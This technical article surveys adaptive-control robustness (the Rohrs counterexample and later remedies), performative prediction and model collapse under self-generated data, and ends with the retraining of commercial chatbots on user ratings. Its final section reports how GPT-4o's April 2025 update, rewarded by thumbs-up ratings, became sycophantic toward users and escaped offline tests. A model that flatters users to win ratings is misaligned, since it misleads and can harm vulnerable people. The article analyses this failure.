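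Galatolo and Lippi measured how strongly a lack of variation slows learning in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (November 2026). Their controller adjusts four weights to cancel a cubic force, which is tiny near the plant's resting position. Random noise provides the only variation. The slowest part of the learning takes about 2,300 steps at a noise level of 0.18 and about 78,000 at 0.10. The time grows roughly as the inverse sixth power of the noise. The experiment reduced the noise directly, but better control has a similar effect because it also keeps the plant closer to rest.

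Galatolo and Lippi prove that this system's weights converge from nearby starting points at any noise level above zero if the learning rate is small enough. The proof is of limited use over a realistic period, because after 40,000 steps at the lower noise level, the controller had learned the right correction only close to the resting position, where the plant spent nearly all its time. Its correction was still badly wrong farther out, so a large push could expose errors that had not affected its normal performance.

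## The Rohrs counterexample and the dispute over it

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested adaptive algorithms that theorists had just proved stable. When he added a little fast behaviour that the proofs had left out, the algorithms became unstable. Rohrs presented the results with Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein at a conference in 1982. The journal version is Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

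They challenged an assumption shared by all the proofs, that the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*. This is the highest power of $s$ in the denominator of the plant's transfer function minus the highest power in the numerator. Nobody knows this number for a real machine, because small delays and vibrations keep adding to it at high frequencies.

### The plant and the controller

The plant in most of the simulations was

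$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u.$$

The designer knows about only the first factor. The second raises the relative degree from one to three, but it looks harmless because, for a sine wave at 1 radian per second, it changes the size of the output by only 0.4% and delays it by about an eighth of a second.

The reference model is $3/(s+3)$, and the controller applies $u = k_y y + k_r r$, where $r$ is the command. With $e = y - y_m$ as the tracking error, it adjusts its two gains by

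$$\frac{dk_y}{dt} = -e\,y, \qquad \frac{dk_r}{dt} = -e\,r.$$

The second equation is Parks's Lyapunov rule, and the first extends it to the feedback gain. Without the second factor, the gains $k_y = -1$ and $k_r = 1.5$ would match the model exactly, and the proof would guarantee stability for every bounded command.

With the second factor included and the gains fixed, the loop is stable only when $k_y$ is between $-17.03$ and $0.5$. At the lower limit, it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle. All the simulations started well inside the stable range, at $k_y = -0.65$ and $k_r = 1.14$.

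### What happened in each simulation

The table gives the commands and the disturbances, which were added to the measured output. The times are the lengths of the published plots, so they only approximate the times of failure.

| Command $r$ | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| $0.3 + 2\sin 8t$ | none | no instability in 20 seconds |
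| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | 3 | unstable within 1,120 seconds |

In the first run, the gains and the output's oscillation grew steadily and then very fast. In the fourth, the output seemed to settle into a small regular oscillation while $k_y$ drifted away. The fifth run also looked settled for a long time, with a constant error.

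A sixth run used a slower and less damped neglected factor, $100/(s^2+8s+100)$, with a command of 2 and a disturbance of only $0.1\sin 8t$. The gains drifted more slowly, but less drift was enough to cause instability, so it began after about the same time as in the fourth run.

The fifth run is simple enough to work out by hand. The measured output settles at $3/(1-2k_y)$ and the model's output is zero, so

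$$\frac{dk_y}{dt} = -\frac{9}{(1-2k_y)^2}.$$

This brings $k_y$ to the limit of $-17.03$ after about 800 seconds. The oscillation starts from almost nothing and takes a few more minutes to become visible, which fits the plot.

In the third and fourth runs the command is constant, and any gains with $k_y + k_r = 0.5$ produce the right average output. The disturbance appears in both $e$ and $y$, so their product is positive on average and pushes $k_y down$, while $k_r$ rises to compensate. If the oscillation left in the measured output has amplitude $A$, each gain moves by about $A^2/4$ per second. By this estimate $k_y$ reaches its limit after 80 seconds in the third run and 590 in the fourth, close to the plotted times. The gains drift faster in the third run because at 16.1 radians per second stronger feedback amplifies the disturbance instead of reducing it.

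### Two operators with infinite gain

Rohrs and colleagues explained the failures by treating the learning rule as a component with an input and an output. The *gain* of such a component is the largest possible ratio of its output's size to its input's size, measured over any length of time.

Take the component that turns the error into a change in a parameter. It multiplies the error by a signal $w$, such as the command or the output, and adds up the result over time. Suppose both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes $a$ and $c$ and a phase difference $\phi$. Their product has the average $\tfrac12 ac\cos\phi$, so the parameter changes by

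$$\tfrac12\, a c\, t\cos\phi$$

plus terms that stay bounded. An error of constant size therefore produces a parameter change that grows for ever, and no finite number limits the ratio. The second component turns the error into a change in the controller's command. It multiplies the parameter change by $w$ again, so its gain is infinite too.

The proofs held despite this because they relied on phase. The size of the learning rule's gain doesn't matter if the rest of the loop is positive real, meaning that its output never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle. Neglected dynamics break that condition at high frequencies. The loop can then fail because corrections return half a cycle late, as with the MIT rule, or because the parameters drift, which a disturbance at any frequency can cause.

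However, a system with infinite gain can still be part of a stable loop. An integrator, which adds up past errors, has infinite gain by this definition, and many industrial controllers contain one. These controllers work because feedback brings the average error to zero. Similarly, whether the sum in an adaptive controller keeps growing depends on the signals in the loop.

### Åström's and Anderson's explanation

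The journal printed a one-page commentary by Karl Johan Åström after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. Åström accepted the simulations but thought that infinite gain did not explain the whole problem. He saw the main problem as a lack of persistent excitation, because a constant command lets this controller's two gains drift until the neglected dynamics make the loop unstable. A sine wave can determine both gains, but its frequency must be low enough for the model to be accurate and its amplitude large enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise.

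The importance of frequency is easy to check on this plant. For a sine wave at $\omega$ radians per second, the output matches the model exactly when

$$k_r = \frac{3(259-\omega^2)}{458}, \qquad k_y = -k_r - \frac{31\omega^2 - 229}{458}.$$

At 3 radians per second these gains are 1.64 and $-1.75$, not far from the ideal values. At 8 they are 1.28 and $-5.11$, which is still safe. At 16.1 they are 0 and $-17.03$, exactly at the edge of instability, so a controller that learned perfectly from this sine wave would barely keep the loop stable.

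The first simulation never got that far, because $k_r$ starts by moving the wrong way, as averaging the update over a cycle shows. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output moves opposite to the command, while the model's output still moves slightly with it. So when the command is high, the plant's output is too low and the rule raises $k_r$, which makes the opposite movement larger.

Anderson's 2005 review similarly attributed some failures to uninformative inputs and others to strong input at frequencies where the model was bad. Anderson also pointed out that the theorems gave sufficient conditions for stability, so a controller that violates them will not necessarily fail. The second simulation, for example, had the same plant, the same broken assumption and an even larger sine wave, but it remained stable.

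This explanation is better than the one based on infinite gain because it accounts for the stable run as well as the unstable ones. But it came after the proofs, and a designer who relied on the theorem in 1980 had no reason to avoid a command at 16.1 radians per second, since the theorem covered every bounded command.

### What changed between 1982 and 1985

The first version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), made much stronger claims. It concluded that "none of the adaptive algorithms considered can be used with confidence" in practical designs, and reported that disturbances of a few millionths caused instability within a short simulation.

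Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic found errors in those simulations. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thanked them and published corrected runs in a report with the same title as the later journal paper. The correction changed the constant disturbance in one run from 0.000003 to 3. Rohrs and colleagues noted that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. By that rule, the original disturbance would have taken about 25 million years to cause instability. The gains still drift however small the disturbance is, but the drift has no practical importance for a disturbance this small.

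Rohrs and colleagues also softened their conclusions. In 1983 they still held that the algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. By 1985 they accepted them where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" could guarantee stability. They also conceded that sufficient excitation might overcome some of the problems, but warned that this might work only if modelling errors were extremely small. The excitation also had to be mostly at low frequencies, they said, and Åström agreed. He ended his commentary by thanking Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment".

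The dispute did not overturn the central finding. The stability theorem was correct, but its guarantee depended on an assumption that no real machine satisfies.

### A test for later designs

Designers began testing new methods on the same plant. The example also appears in machine learning research, where *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) cites it as evidence that adaptive control lacked robustness.

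Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used projection to keep $k_y$ above $-16.7$, just inside the stable range. They held $k_r$ at 1.5, so only $k_y$ could adapt. With the command from the first simulation, $k_y$ reached its limit after 1,377.5 seconds and stayed there. Without the limit, the system became unstable. They proved that every signal stays bounded for any bounded command, but boundedness doesn't ensure good control. With a constant command of 10, the system cycled endlessly. The theorem also requires the loop to be stable with the gain at its limit, which a designer can check only with some knowledge of the neglected dynamics.

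NASA's *optimal control modification* adds a kind of leakage that grows with the square of the signals. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, applies it to the Rohrs plant:

$$\frac{dk_y}{dt} = -\gamma\,(e\,y + \nu y^2 k_y), \qquad \frac{dk_r}{dt} = -\gamma\,(e\,r + \nu r^2 k_r).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the adaptation rate and $\nu$ sets the strength of the leak. If adaptation is very fast, both brackets go to zero, so $k_y y$ and $k_r r$ each approach $-e/\nu$. The command is then

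$$u = -\frac{2e}{\nu},$$

which is ordinary feedback with a fixed gain of $2/\nu$. It is stable if this gain is below 17.03, so $\nu$ must be above 0.117. Nguyen chose 0.426 because the loop can then tolerate an extra delay of an eighth of a cycle at its critical frequency. The price is that the output settles at only about 90% of a constant command.

This lets engineers calculate $\nu$, whereas Nguyen notes that they tune sigma-modification and e-modification by trial and error. But the calculation assumes a linear plant and very fast adaptation, and it uses the full transfer function, including the factor that the engineer is assumed not to know. In practice an engineer would have to choose $\nu$ from a cautious guess about that factor.

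Valavani later helped run the test in flight. In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) put adaptive controllers on a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot. Their software added a lag to the aircraft's measured turn rate. This test was harder than the original because the lag also affected frequencies at which the aircraft normally responds. The half-cycle delay now occurred at 1.6 radians per second.

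They first connected the flight hardware to a simulated aircraft. A standard adaptive controller followed slow commands well. With commands at 1 radian per second, it burst for about 20 seconds, sending the autopilot turn commands of up to 100 degrees per second, and then recovered. At 1.6 radians per second, its parameters drifted and it became unstable. E-modification kept the system stable, but the aircraft barely followed even slow commands.

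The L1 controller remained stable throughout these trials and in flight. It estimates the combined effect of all model errors and disturbances very quickly, then passes the correction through a filter that removes fast changes. This lets the controller learn fast while the command that reaches the aircraft changes slowly. The filter also limits performance, and tracking got worse with faster commands, as the theory predicts.

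L1 control also assumes that the filter, the reference model and the real plant together satisfy a stability condition, and that the disturbance does not change too steeply with the output. Dobrokhodov and colleagues used the stability condition to tune the controller for the aircraft without the added lag. A guarantee for the aircraft with the lag would require checking the condition again.

Current theorems include such limits as explicit conditions. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability with unmodelled dynamics as long as their size stays below a fixed threshold. When a neural network models the plant, a larger network may reduce the modelling error but can also lower the threshold that the error has to stay below.

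## Updating from data the system has itself shaped

The controllers in the Rohrs experiments adjust their gains continuously. Many other systems change in steps. They run one version for a while, learn from the data it produced, install a new version and start again. Control engineers call this iterative identification and redesign, and machine learning teams call it retraining. Because the current version helped to shape the data, the data can be a poor guide to how the next version will behave.

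### A model that fits under only one controller

Anderson argued that a model identified in a running loop is valid only for a limited range of controllers. Suppose the engineer's model is $1/(s+1)$, the real plant is $(s+1)/(0.1s+1)$, and the controller applies $u = K(r-y)$. The output then follows the command according to

$$\frac{KP}{1+KP},$$

where $P$ is the plant. If $KP$ is large, this is close to 1 whatever $P$ is. With $K = 100$ and a command at 1 radian per second, the real output differs from the model's prediction by only 1.5% of the command, so the model looks good.

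Now the engineer lowers $K$ to 1 so that the loop will ignore fast commands. At 10 radians per second, the model predicts an output one tenth the size of the command, but the real output is nine tenths the size of the command. The earlier data did contain a warning, but it was in $u$ rather than in the output. With $K = 100$ and the same fast command, the model predicts that $u$ will swing 9.9 times as far as $r$, but in the real loop it swings 0.14 times as far.

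A model can also fail when the gain goes up, and then the loop may become unstable. For the Rohrs plant, the designer's model $2/(s+1)$ predicts that a feedback gain of $K$ gives a decay rate of $1+2K$. At $K = 1$ the predicted rate is 3, and the real loop settles smoothly in about a second. A designer encouraged by this might ask for a rate of 41, which needs $K = 20$, but the real loop is unstable for $K$ above 17.03.

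### Small steps, and tests before a switch

One remedy is to limit how far the controller may change at once. The numerical difference between two gains is a bad measure of this, because going from 100 to 50 hardly affects a loop and going from 2 to 1 may affect it a lot. Engineers use a *gap metric* instead. In one version, the distance between two positive gains is

$$d = \frac{|K_1 - K_2|}{\sqrt{(1+K_1^2)(1+K_2^2)}},$$

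which is 0.01 for the change from 100 to 50 and 0.32 for the change from 2 to 1. The current loop has a stability margin

$$b = \min_\omega \frac{|1 + K_1P(i\omega)|}{\sqrt{(1+K_1^2)(1+|P(i\omega)|^2)}}.$$

If the current loop is stable and the distance $d$ is less than the margin $b$, the new gain will also keep the loop stable. The engineer can measure $P(i\omega)$ while the current controller runs, so the test doesn't depend on the model. For the Rohrs plant at $K_1 = 1$, the margin is 0.59. The test therefore allows the gain to rise as high as 6.6 but rejects a jump to 20, for which the distance is 0.67. The test is conservative, since gains up to 17 would keep the loop stable.

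The *windsurfing* method is named after how beginners learn the sport, starting in easy conditions. The engineer begins with a slow loop, fits a model to its data, designs a slightly faster loop and compares its behaviour with the model's prediction. On the Rohrs plant, raising the decay rate from 3 to 10 produces a 28% overshoot where the model predicts none. This overshoot harmlessly reveals the neglected lag, and the engineer can refit the model before going further.

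Sometimes no controller can reach the goal. A plant with a one-second delay cannot respond within half a second, and a rule that keeps raising the gain to get there will eventually destabilise the loop. A good method therefore needs a way to detect when the goal is out of reach. Windsurfing does this by checking whether a freshly fitted model yields a faster design with an adequate stability margin. If it doesn't, the goal is out of reach.

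*Multiple-model adaptive control* changes the controller in larger steps. Engineers prepare a set of controllers, each designed for a different model of the plant, and a supervising program connects the one whose model has recently predicted best. This helps when the plant changes abruptly. But the model that predicts best under the present controller may be paired with a controller that destabilises the real plant, so the supervisor should test a candidate before connecting it, for example with the gap metric.

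Controllers that are each stable alone can become unstable when a supervisor switches between them. Suppose a system has two deviations. Controller A sets the first deviation to twice the second, and the second to zero. Controller B does the reverse. Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. If the supervisor alternates them, a deviation of 1 can grow to 2, then 4, then 8.

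Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, prevent this for neural controllers that a program re-optimises during operation. A new controller may take over at a moment when the size $|x|$ of the plant's state satisfies

$$|x| \le \frac{r}{\gamma_F(\gamma_M + 1)}.$$

Here $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_M$ bound how strongly the plant and the new controller can amplify their inputs, and $r$ is a budget for the disturbance that this switch may cause. If the plant's bound is 2, the controller's is 4 and the budget is 0.1, the switch is allowed only when the state is within 0.01 of rest, and otherwise the old controller stays. The designer chooses budgets with a finite total, so the disturbance added by switching is limited no matter how many switches occur.

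The new controller need not be optimal, so the program can stop optimising early without risking stability, but the plant must already be stable or have a basic stabilising controller underneath. The theorem also assumes an exact model of the plant, because the controller calculates the disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state. The theorem rules out instability from switching controllers, but not instability from the kind of wrong model that Anderson warned about.

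### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a general theory of models that influence their own data. The theory covers traffic forecasts and recommendations, and would also apply to chatbots that companies retrain on user ratings.

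Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Retraining chooses the parameters that would have had the lowest average loss on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model.

The theorem uses three numbers. Changing the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ when the parameters or the data move by 1. The curvature of the loss is at least $\gamma$. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, their data therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the slopes of their average losses differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon$, and the retrained models are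 at most $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart. When

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

each retraining brings any two models closer together, so retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions does.

Their simplest example has squared loss, for which $\beta = \gamma$, and data that always equal $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. Retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t$. For $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, this converges to

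$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a start at 0, the model moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, it moves to 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and reaches 26 after ten rounds and 187 after twenty. Each model fits its training data perfectly, and the error appears only after release. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, that error grows by 20% each round.

When $\varepsilon = 1.2$, a stable model still exists at $\theta = -5$, but retraining moves the parameter away from it. Smaller updates don't prevent this. If each round moves the parameter only a fraction $g$ of the way to the new fit, its distance from $-5$ grows by a factor of $1 + 0.2g$ per round, which is above 1 for every positive $g$. The MIT rule has the same problem when its averaged correction has the wrong sign. Smaller updates can help when predictions are self-defeating, as when drivers crowd onto the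 road that a forecast recommended. With $\varepsilon = -1.5$, full retraining makes the parameter swing more and more widely around the stable value, but moving it only halfway to the new fit cuts the distance to a quarter each round.

A stable model also may not have the lowest loss. In another of their examples, the outcome is a coin flip whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a natural bias of 0.1 and an influence of 0.3, retraining settles at a parameter of 0.14, but 0.25 gives the lowest loss. The higher value pushes the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. If the outcomes are people's loan defaults, nobody should want a model that reduces its loss this way, so the stable model may be better.

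The theorem requires a loss with enough curvature in the model's parameters, and the losses of neural networks generally don't have it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes this requirement by assuming more about how the data respond to the model.

### When the model's influence is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty $\delta\theta^2$ on large predictions. In the example above, retraining becomes

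$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{1+\varepsilon\theta_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges whenever $|\varepsilon| < 1+\delta$. A penalty above 0.2 is therefore enough for the case that diverged. This is the same idea as leakage in adaptive control, and it has a similar cost. With $\delta = 1$ the model settles at 1.25, although the data then equal 2.5.

Hardt's defence is that a platform often needs only a ranking. Suppose a video's watch time depends partly on its quality and partly on how strongly the platform promotes it, and that promotion depends on the predicted watch time. If promotion has the same effect on every video, the penalty rescales all predictions by the same factor and the ranking by quality does not change. Hardt also shows how to measure the influence of predictions on watch time from two retrainings. With $\delta = 1$ and a start at 0, the model moves by 0.5 and then by 0.3. Multiplying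 the ratio of the second step to the first, 0.6, by $1+\delta$ gives an influence of 1.2.

The ranking is less reliable if promotion affects some videos more than others. If one video has a quality of 1 and an influence of 0.2, and another has a quality of 0.8 and an influence of 0.9, their predictions settle at 1.25 and 8 without a penalty. With $\delta = 1$ they settle at 0.56 and 0.73, so the worse video still ranks higher. Hardt's equations allow for such distortions, but the paper's optimistic conclusion that retraining settles on item quality does not apply here.

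Abrupt responses to predictions cause a different problem. Suppose a school helps only students whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half, and that everyone who gets help graduates and nobody else does. If the model predicts 0 for every student, they all get help and graduate, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. The school then stops helping, nobody graduates, and the prediction returns to 0, which means no single model is stable. The real effect is milder, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the likelihood of graduating does jump at such a cutoff.

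They prove that a random mixture of models can be stable however people respond, meaning that no single fixed model would have a noticeably lower loss on the data the mixture generates. To build the mixture, a team runs any learning algorithm whose average regret goes to zero, keeps every model it produces, and picks one at random for each use. This avoids the difficulty of finding a single stable model, which can be computationally intractable when the model's influence on the data is strong, even if a stable model exists.

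A model can meet this guarantee and still predict badly. In the school example, gradient descent with small steps hovers around one half, so students get help in about half of the rounds. The mixture is stable, but every prediction is wrong by about one half. Algorithms with low regret also usually need limits on the parameters. If $\theta$ must stay between 0 and 10 in the example with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, it rises to 10 and stays there while the data equal 13. This also counts as stable, because no permitted value of $\theta$ would fit those data better.

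*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what a team can learn about people who are not yet in its data. In the worst case it considers, an app's existing users make its predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the predictions look most accurate when the data are most misleading. The paper also finds a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, which resembles the conflict between control and identification in adaptive control.

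### Training on a model's own outputs

A generative model can shape its future training data more directly, by producing them. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*, and they often study it with a bell curve. Draw 100 samples from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 samples from that one, and so on. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the expected loss in the first fit, which applies equally to each later one. The usual estimate measures the spread around the samples' own average, which is closer to them than the true mean is. This makes the variance too small by a factor of 99/100 on average. After 100 rounds the expected variance is

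$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

of the original. A typical run does worse, with about 13% left, because a few runs with a large variance raise the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the formula and keeps the expected variance constant, but Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) note in *Collapse or Thrive?* that the variance still goes to zero in the long run. Random rises and falls of equal percentage do not cancel, since a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. The estimated mean also drifts, as parameters do when nothing pulls them back. Larger samples slow the loss of variance, but *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that it stays above zero only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

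The result changes completely if each round keeps all earlier data. The $k$th batch of 100 then makes up only $1/k$ of the pool, so only $1/k$ of its sampling error reaches the pooled mean. If the original variance is $\sigma^2$, this adds at most $\sigma^2/(100k^2)$ to the variance of the estimated mean. The total over all rounds is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{100}\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \cdots\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{100}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 0.016\,\sigma^2.$$

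Turgeman and Tirer prove that the expected variance falls short of the true variance by exactly the variance of the estimated mean. The expected variance therefore never falls below about 98.4% of the original, which agrees with an exact formula from Kazdan and colleagues. This holds even though the share of real data in the pool shrinks towards zero, because each new batch has less weight than the last, much as it would with a learning rate that shrinks over time. As with a shrinking learning rate, the drawback is slow adaptation. After 100 rounds, a real change in the world would move the estimate by only about 1% per batch.

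Kazdan and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models when they repeatedly fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, starting from about 12,500 real examples. Performance on real data got steadily worse when each round used only the previous model's outputs, but not when the training set kept the real examples and all earlier models' outputs. Training on this growing pool takes more compute each round, so in other experiments they used a fixed-size random sample of it. The error rose further than with the full pool but usually levelled off.

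### How much fresh data is enough

Keeping old data limits the error but doesn't remove it. Removing it requires new information from outside the loop. Turgeman and Tirer calculate how much is needed in the bell-curve case, using a training procedure that keeps all data and cannot distinguish real samples from generated ones. Any fixed share of real data in the new batches, however small, eventually brings the estimates back to the true values. This holds even if the share shrinks to zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

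If less than half of each new batch is generated, the estimated mean converges at the same rate as with purely real data, but above one half, convergence slows sharply. To halve the squared error of the mean, the pool must grow 32-fold when 90% of new data is generated, and about $10^{15}$-fold at 99%. At 90%, the error rises before it falls. Convergence can also be very slow in adaptive control when persistent excitation is weak.

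Hardt's analysis of language models helps to locate the cause. It assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting, and under those assumptions a model trained only on its own output does not change at all. Collapse must therefore come from errors in sampling and fitting, which each round passes to the next. Suppose every round adds an error of size $e$ and trains on 90% output from the latest model and 10% fresh data. If the errors all point the same way, they build up to

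$$e + 0.9e + 0.81e + \cdots = 10e.$$

Experiments with neural networks are less encouraging than the bell-curve theorem. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the kind of model behind many image generators. It reports that when older data was discarded and only 10% of each round's data was fresh, the output drifted further from the true distribution each round. Turgeman and Tirer kept the older data when they trained such a model on small photographs, and image quality stayed better than at the start with every share of real images they tried. With a large share of generated images, though, the improvement eventually stopped, which their theorem does not predict.

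Researchers still disagree about whether these remedies work. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proved that accumulating data keeps the error of linear models bounded, while *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) lists other work that found collapse even with mixed data, or argued that accumulation only delays it. They disagree partly because some researchers define collapse as error that grows without limit, and others as a model improving less with additional data than it would if all the data were real. A training procedure that keeps its old data can prevent unlimited error growth and still produce a model that improves less than it would with real data.

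## Commercial models retrained on users' reactions

A chatbot that a company retrains on user ratings helps produce its own training data, as in performative prediction. OpenAI and Cursor have published accounts of training on users' reactions, including some of what went wrong. OpenAI updated its model every few months, and people approved each release. Cursor updates its models every few hours.

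### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to the model in a year.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

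For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had already used in some form. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

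A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can add up to a problem. Let $f$ be the amount of flattery. Suppose the primary reward falls as $f^2$, the ratings rise as $2f$, and the ratings have weight $w$ in the total:

$$R = 2wf - (1-w)f^2.$$

Training that maximises $R$ ends at

$$f = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.14 to the flattery. Making three changes of that size at once raises $w$ to 0.4 and adds 0.56, a third more than the total from testing each change separately. The real rewards are far more complicated, and OpenAI did not publish how it weighted them. But the primary reward acts here as leakage does in a controller, and weakening it lets the model settle further from where its designers want it.

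### What the tests showed

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of questions. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured flattery, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, discourages it. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

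*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail about the update, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had several candidates for the update. The one staff came to call HH did best in A/B tests, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going.

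The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged flattery, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. In both accounts, people had doubts and OpenAI went by the numbers anyway.

The A/B tests could hardly have caught the model's flattery. They measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings, so flattery that was highly rewarded in training was likely to do well in the tests too.

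### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that the model flattered them. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

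That earlier version, from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Rohrs and colleagues had accepted adaptive controllers where a known stable backup was available, but nobody had established that OpenAI's backup was free of the fault.

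People noticed the obvious flattery within days, but more serious harm took much longer to come to light. Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Some of them might have had a crisis anyway, so the cases do not show how much the retraining contributed. OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August.

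After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes.

Its plan to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction is less reassuring, because people may stay satisfied with a flattering adviser for a long time. HH had also done better on daily return, a slower measure than a rating. 新浪网's *《科学》重磅* (2026), a Chinese news article, summarises a March 2026 study in *Science* on advice about personal relationships. Flattering AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to watch how often people returned.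 In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Cursor Tab and the reward for an accepted suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. A low acceptance rate means the model keeps distracting programmers with bad suggestions, so Cursor wanted it to learn when to show nothing.

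In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns $-0.25$, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only if $p$ is above 25%. It doesn't need to calculate $p$, because training makes suggestions more common in situations where they have earned a positive reward and less common where they have not. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

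The training method is called a policy gradient. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $R$ be the reward. The average reward $J$ then rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

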